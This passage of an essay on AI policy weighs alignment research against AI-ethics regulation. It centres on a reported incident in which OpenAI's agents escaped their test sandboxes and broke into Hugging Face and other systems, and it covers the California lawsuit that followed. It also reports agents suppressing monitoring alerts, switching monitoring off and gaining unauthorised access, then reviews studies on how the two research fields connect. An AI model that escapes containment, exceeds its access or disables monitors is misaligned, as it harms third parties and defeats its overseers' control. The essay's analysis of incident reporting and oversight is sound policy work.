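Managers also failed. OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Investigating such signs doesn't require a theory of machine values.

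On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither is a law about AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed evidence that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

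Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and its sandbox. But he also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". So a state consumer protection case relies partly on the kind of warning that critics have called a distraction from such cases.

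OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, for example, had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. That the problem is shared is a good argument for a rule that covers every laboratory, but a weaker defence for OpenAI, since a court can still ask what the company did once it knew. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

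The new state laws on catastrophic risk were of little use here. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The public learned of it because the companies volunteered the information. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

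Older laws have gaps too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, mostly punishes people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) say it is unclear whether a company is liable when an autonomous agent breaks in without anyone telling it to.

### How each can make the other more useful

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one rule that a government could enforce. Alignment research can make more rules enforceable. For example, a company can't obey a rule to report every loss of control if it fails to notice some of them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Better monitors for AI agents, built by alignment researchers, would make such a rule easier to follow and harder to evade by claiming ignorance.

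METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. It has already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Investigators would try to establish why the agents misbehaved and how their training produced that behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. The procedure is voluntary for now, but a legislature could require it and specify which incidents need an outside investigation and who pays for it.

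Bonta's lawsuit already draws on the companies' safety research. He cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites a later OpenAI finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Without the company's researchers, a prosecutor would need much more time and expertise to discover these facts.

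The law can in turn give companies a reason to pay for safety. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

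But the court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. Besides penalties, Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Those remedies could make it cheaper to build a secure sandbox than to risk another escape. A judge who ordered OpenAI to build one would need experts to explain what "secure" means for software that tries to escape.

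A rule that covers every company can make safety measures less of a competitive disadvantage, which a lawsuit against one company can't do. Suppose better containment would delay each new model by two months. A company that accepts the delay alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every company has to accept it, each loses less, and its safety staff can more easily win the argument for better containment.

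Agencies created to address present harms can also handle dangers that only alignment researchers used to discuss. In January 2026, the California Attorney General's office opened an investigation into nonconsensual sexual images of women and children made with Grok (*Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, 2026). By November, the same office was in court over hundreds of rogue AI agents.

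Legal arguments also carry over from one case to another. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 over harms it blamed on ChatGPT, and its claims included deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General asked the court to end what he called "a dangerous public nuisance", and Bonta later used the same area of law against the escaped agents. By then at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, with claims that it had given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves.

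This kind of experience matters because information is often the hardest thing to get. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court ordered the company to hand over its internal records, or a legislature gave agencies a clearer right to them, investigators could also use that power in a case about biased software.

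### How they can get in each other's way

Safety progress can speed up deployment. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, and alignment researchers halve that rate. If hospitals then trust the chatbot enough to use it three times as often, the number of dangerous conversations rises by half, even though each conversation is less likely to be dangerous. Patients may still be better off if the other conversations help them. But the developer has less reason to wait for a regulator's approval, and by the time an agency examines the product, millions of people may depend on it.

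Safety work can also reassure lawmakers. OpenAI had sandboxes and monitoring and told the public about them. An official who heard about these precautions had less reason to demand outside inspection. If Bonta is right that OpenAI's own tests had already shown the precautions to be inadequate, the reassurance was misleading. He hasn't shown that it persuaded any legislator to drop a bill, which would take evidence such as an email or a legislator's explanation of a vote.

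Even honest alignment language can affect who people think is responsible. An article in Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI had not described the break-in as negligence or blamed a badly configured sandbox. Calling the break-in an unsolved scientific problem suggests more research as the remedy, much of which OpenAI would do itself, while calling it negligence suggests penalties and court orders. Both descriptions could be true, because nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliable, and a careful company might therefore have tested them behind stronger barriers. But readers who hear only about alignment may not think to ask for penalties or court orders.

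Regulation can hinder alignment research too. Since Bonta is using OpenAI's published findings against it, another company's lawyers might advise its researchers to publish less, or not to look for problems they would have to disclose. A well-designed law can reduce this effect by making reporting compulsory, so that staying silent is riskier than publishing, and by imposing lower penalties on companies that find and report their own failures.

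Rules on catastrophic risk and rules on present harms also compete for time. In Congress, they have mostly competed through bargains over preemption. The coalition that rejected one such bargain in September 2026 could not give the Senate more time to consider both kinds of rules. Enforcement time is limited too. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of Bonta's lawyers, who can't work on hiring software while they work on escaped agents. To pursue both at once, the state would have to pay for more lawyers.

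### Proposals to reconcile the two sides

Since at least 2019, scholars have argued that the conflict between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophe is based on a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is.

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people had overlooked practical connections between these concerns. Research on making today's systems reliable and understandable could help with more powerful ones, and the institutions that governments set up now will influence how they deal with later dangers. On this view, the two kinds of work complement each other over time. Bonta's move from Grok to rogue agents fits the claim about institutions. The claim about research is less certain, since a method that works on today's models might fail on a system clever enough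 to deceive the people testing it.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone located the mistake in the labels. When people call an issue "near-term" or "long-term", they may be talking about any of four things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the issue involves today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects come soon or far in the future.
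- **Certainty:** how well anyone understands the issue.
- **Extremity:** how bad the effects could be.

An issue often fits one camp in some of these respects and the other camp in others. The Hugging Face break-in involved existing models, did immediate damage and is well documented. The damage was modest, but the break-in matters to many researchers because of what more capable agents might do, so it doesn't belong wholly to either camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions help people say what they disagree about, but they aren't enough to decide which issue a donor should fund.

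In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons without resolving their disagreement. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears workplace surveillance could both vote for independent audits. Stix and Maas worried that if the two groups kept fighting, they would lose their chance to influence policy while it was still taking shape. Such an agreement can break down after the law passes, when someone has to decide what the auditors will examine first.

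Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), wanted people to separate evaluating a risk from the politics of risk. For example, how likely AI is to help someone make a dangerous virus is a separate question from who gains when executives talk about it. A critic can consistently hold that the warnings are true and that they benefit AI companies. Sætra and Danaher did not expect disagreement about probabilities to end, but they feared that without a better discussion, governments might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

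Atoosa Kasirzadeh's proposal in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) goes furthest because it changes the usual picture of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption build up and make one another worse. Institutions weaken until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes permanent collapse.

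On this account, a law against manipulation or mass surveillance also guards against existential risk, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to support it. The strength of that reason depends on whether present harms build up in this way. Societies have survived centuries of fraud and discrimination, so Kasirzadeh's argument requires that AI make these harms larger, faster or more closely connected. Even if it does, a law on surveillance might do nothing to stop a decisive catastrophe, so work on the two kinds of risk would still compete for some of the same money.

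Harding and Kirk-Giannini count all work on reducing harm from AI as AI safety, which would remove the boundary by definition. They also want researchers who study social harms to have a voice whenever politicians discuss AI safety. But they concede that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to regulate powerful institutions. If one company's model decided who got public housing in 50 cities, and it decided well, many people would still object that nobody elected the company and that tenants couldn't appeal.

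### How far apart are the two fields?

Two large studies have measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. In their December 2025 study of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

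To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They classed an author as pure safety or pure ethics if all the keywords in that author's papers came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They also found that chains of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

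The 83.1% figure is less striking than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay within their own field. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation includes only pure authors, who have used the vocabulary of just one field. These specialists do collaborate mostly within their own field, but 51% of the regular authors in the network were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both. A single keyword can make an author mixed, so this doesn't mean that half of them seriously study both fields.

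Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 86.4%. Most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics, because in any field a few people write many papers with many colleagues.

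Co-authorship doesn't show what the papers contain. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

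A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers into four groups.

| Group | What the papers do | Number of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or mention it in passing | 3,373 (95.4%) |
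| Compartmentalised coexistence | Connect both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and combine the concerns | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Discuss the other field mainly to reject its framing | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is not by itself cause for alarm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they measured only low scores. Someone developing a new statistical test for bias has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was at first fair to moderate. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

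Open hostility was rare. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other field's framing outright. Safety papers were also more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14%, compared with 1.19% of ethics papers).

The fields overlap most often on value alignment. Roughly a third of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method, such as training a model to follow written principles, to an ethical question, such as whose principles they should be. Confrontational papers often contain objections to that step and express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

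Of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side, 13 discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports. On the ethics side, 1 of the 21 bridging papers and 7 of the 26 confrontational papers did, so the ethicists who wrote about oversight in these papers were more often attacking the safety field than working with it. These numbers are small, but they don't fit the simple view that safety researchers ignore regulation and ethicists defend it.

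Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found technical conflicts that goodwill can't remove. They cite research showing that some methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A regulator who demanded one of these safeguards without checking its effect on the other could make a product worse. Only six papers that connected the fields considered whether individually safe AI systems might be dangerous together, a question that became urgent after the events of July.

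### What reconciliation can hide

Critics of these proposals reply that finding common ground doesn't settle a dispute over priorities. Two groups can agree that bias and loss of control both matter and still disagree completely about how to spend the next $10 million. Calling that disagreement a misunderstanding helps whichever group already has more funding.

Funders of AI safety give far more than the foundations that support AI ethics. If the two fields merged, donors who fear catastrophe would pay for most of the jobs and conferences, and would decide how much work on discrimination to fund, if any. A separate ethics field at least has its own conferences, and researchers who can criticise AI safety without needing its grants.

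Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept part of this criticism. They left out cases in which one field can gain only if the other loses, and they concede that bridging the two fields might sometimes "dilute meaningful AI governance". They also did not study funding, lobbying or politics, which they say may be the main causes of the hostility. They warn that people can invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing what they do. For example, an AI company could add a paragraph on fairness to its safety policy and keep selling the same hiring software.

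The hidden conflict is likely to surface when a new agency starts work. Suppose a coalition of both camps persuades a state to create an agency with ten inspectors and a duty to audit "high-risk AI". Members who fear catastrophe expect the inspectors to test whether frontier models can escape from their sandboxes, while those who care about present harms expect them to test software that screens job applicants and tenants. The inspectors can't do all of this, and by then the campaigners may have moved on to another bill while the companies' lobbyists remain. The coalition could avoid this by debating the agency's priorities sooner and writing them into the law, for instance by reserving six inspectors for one kind of audit and four for the other.
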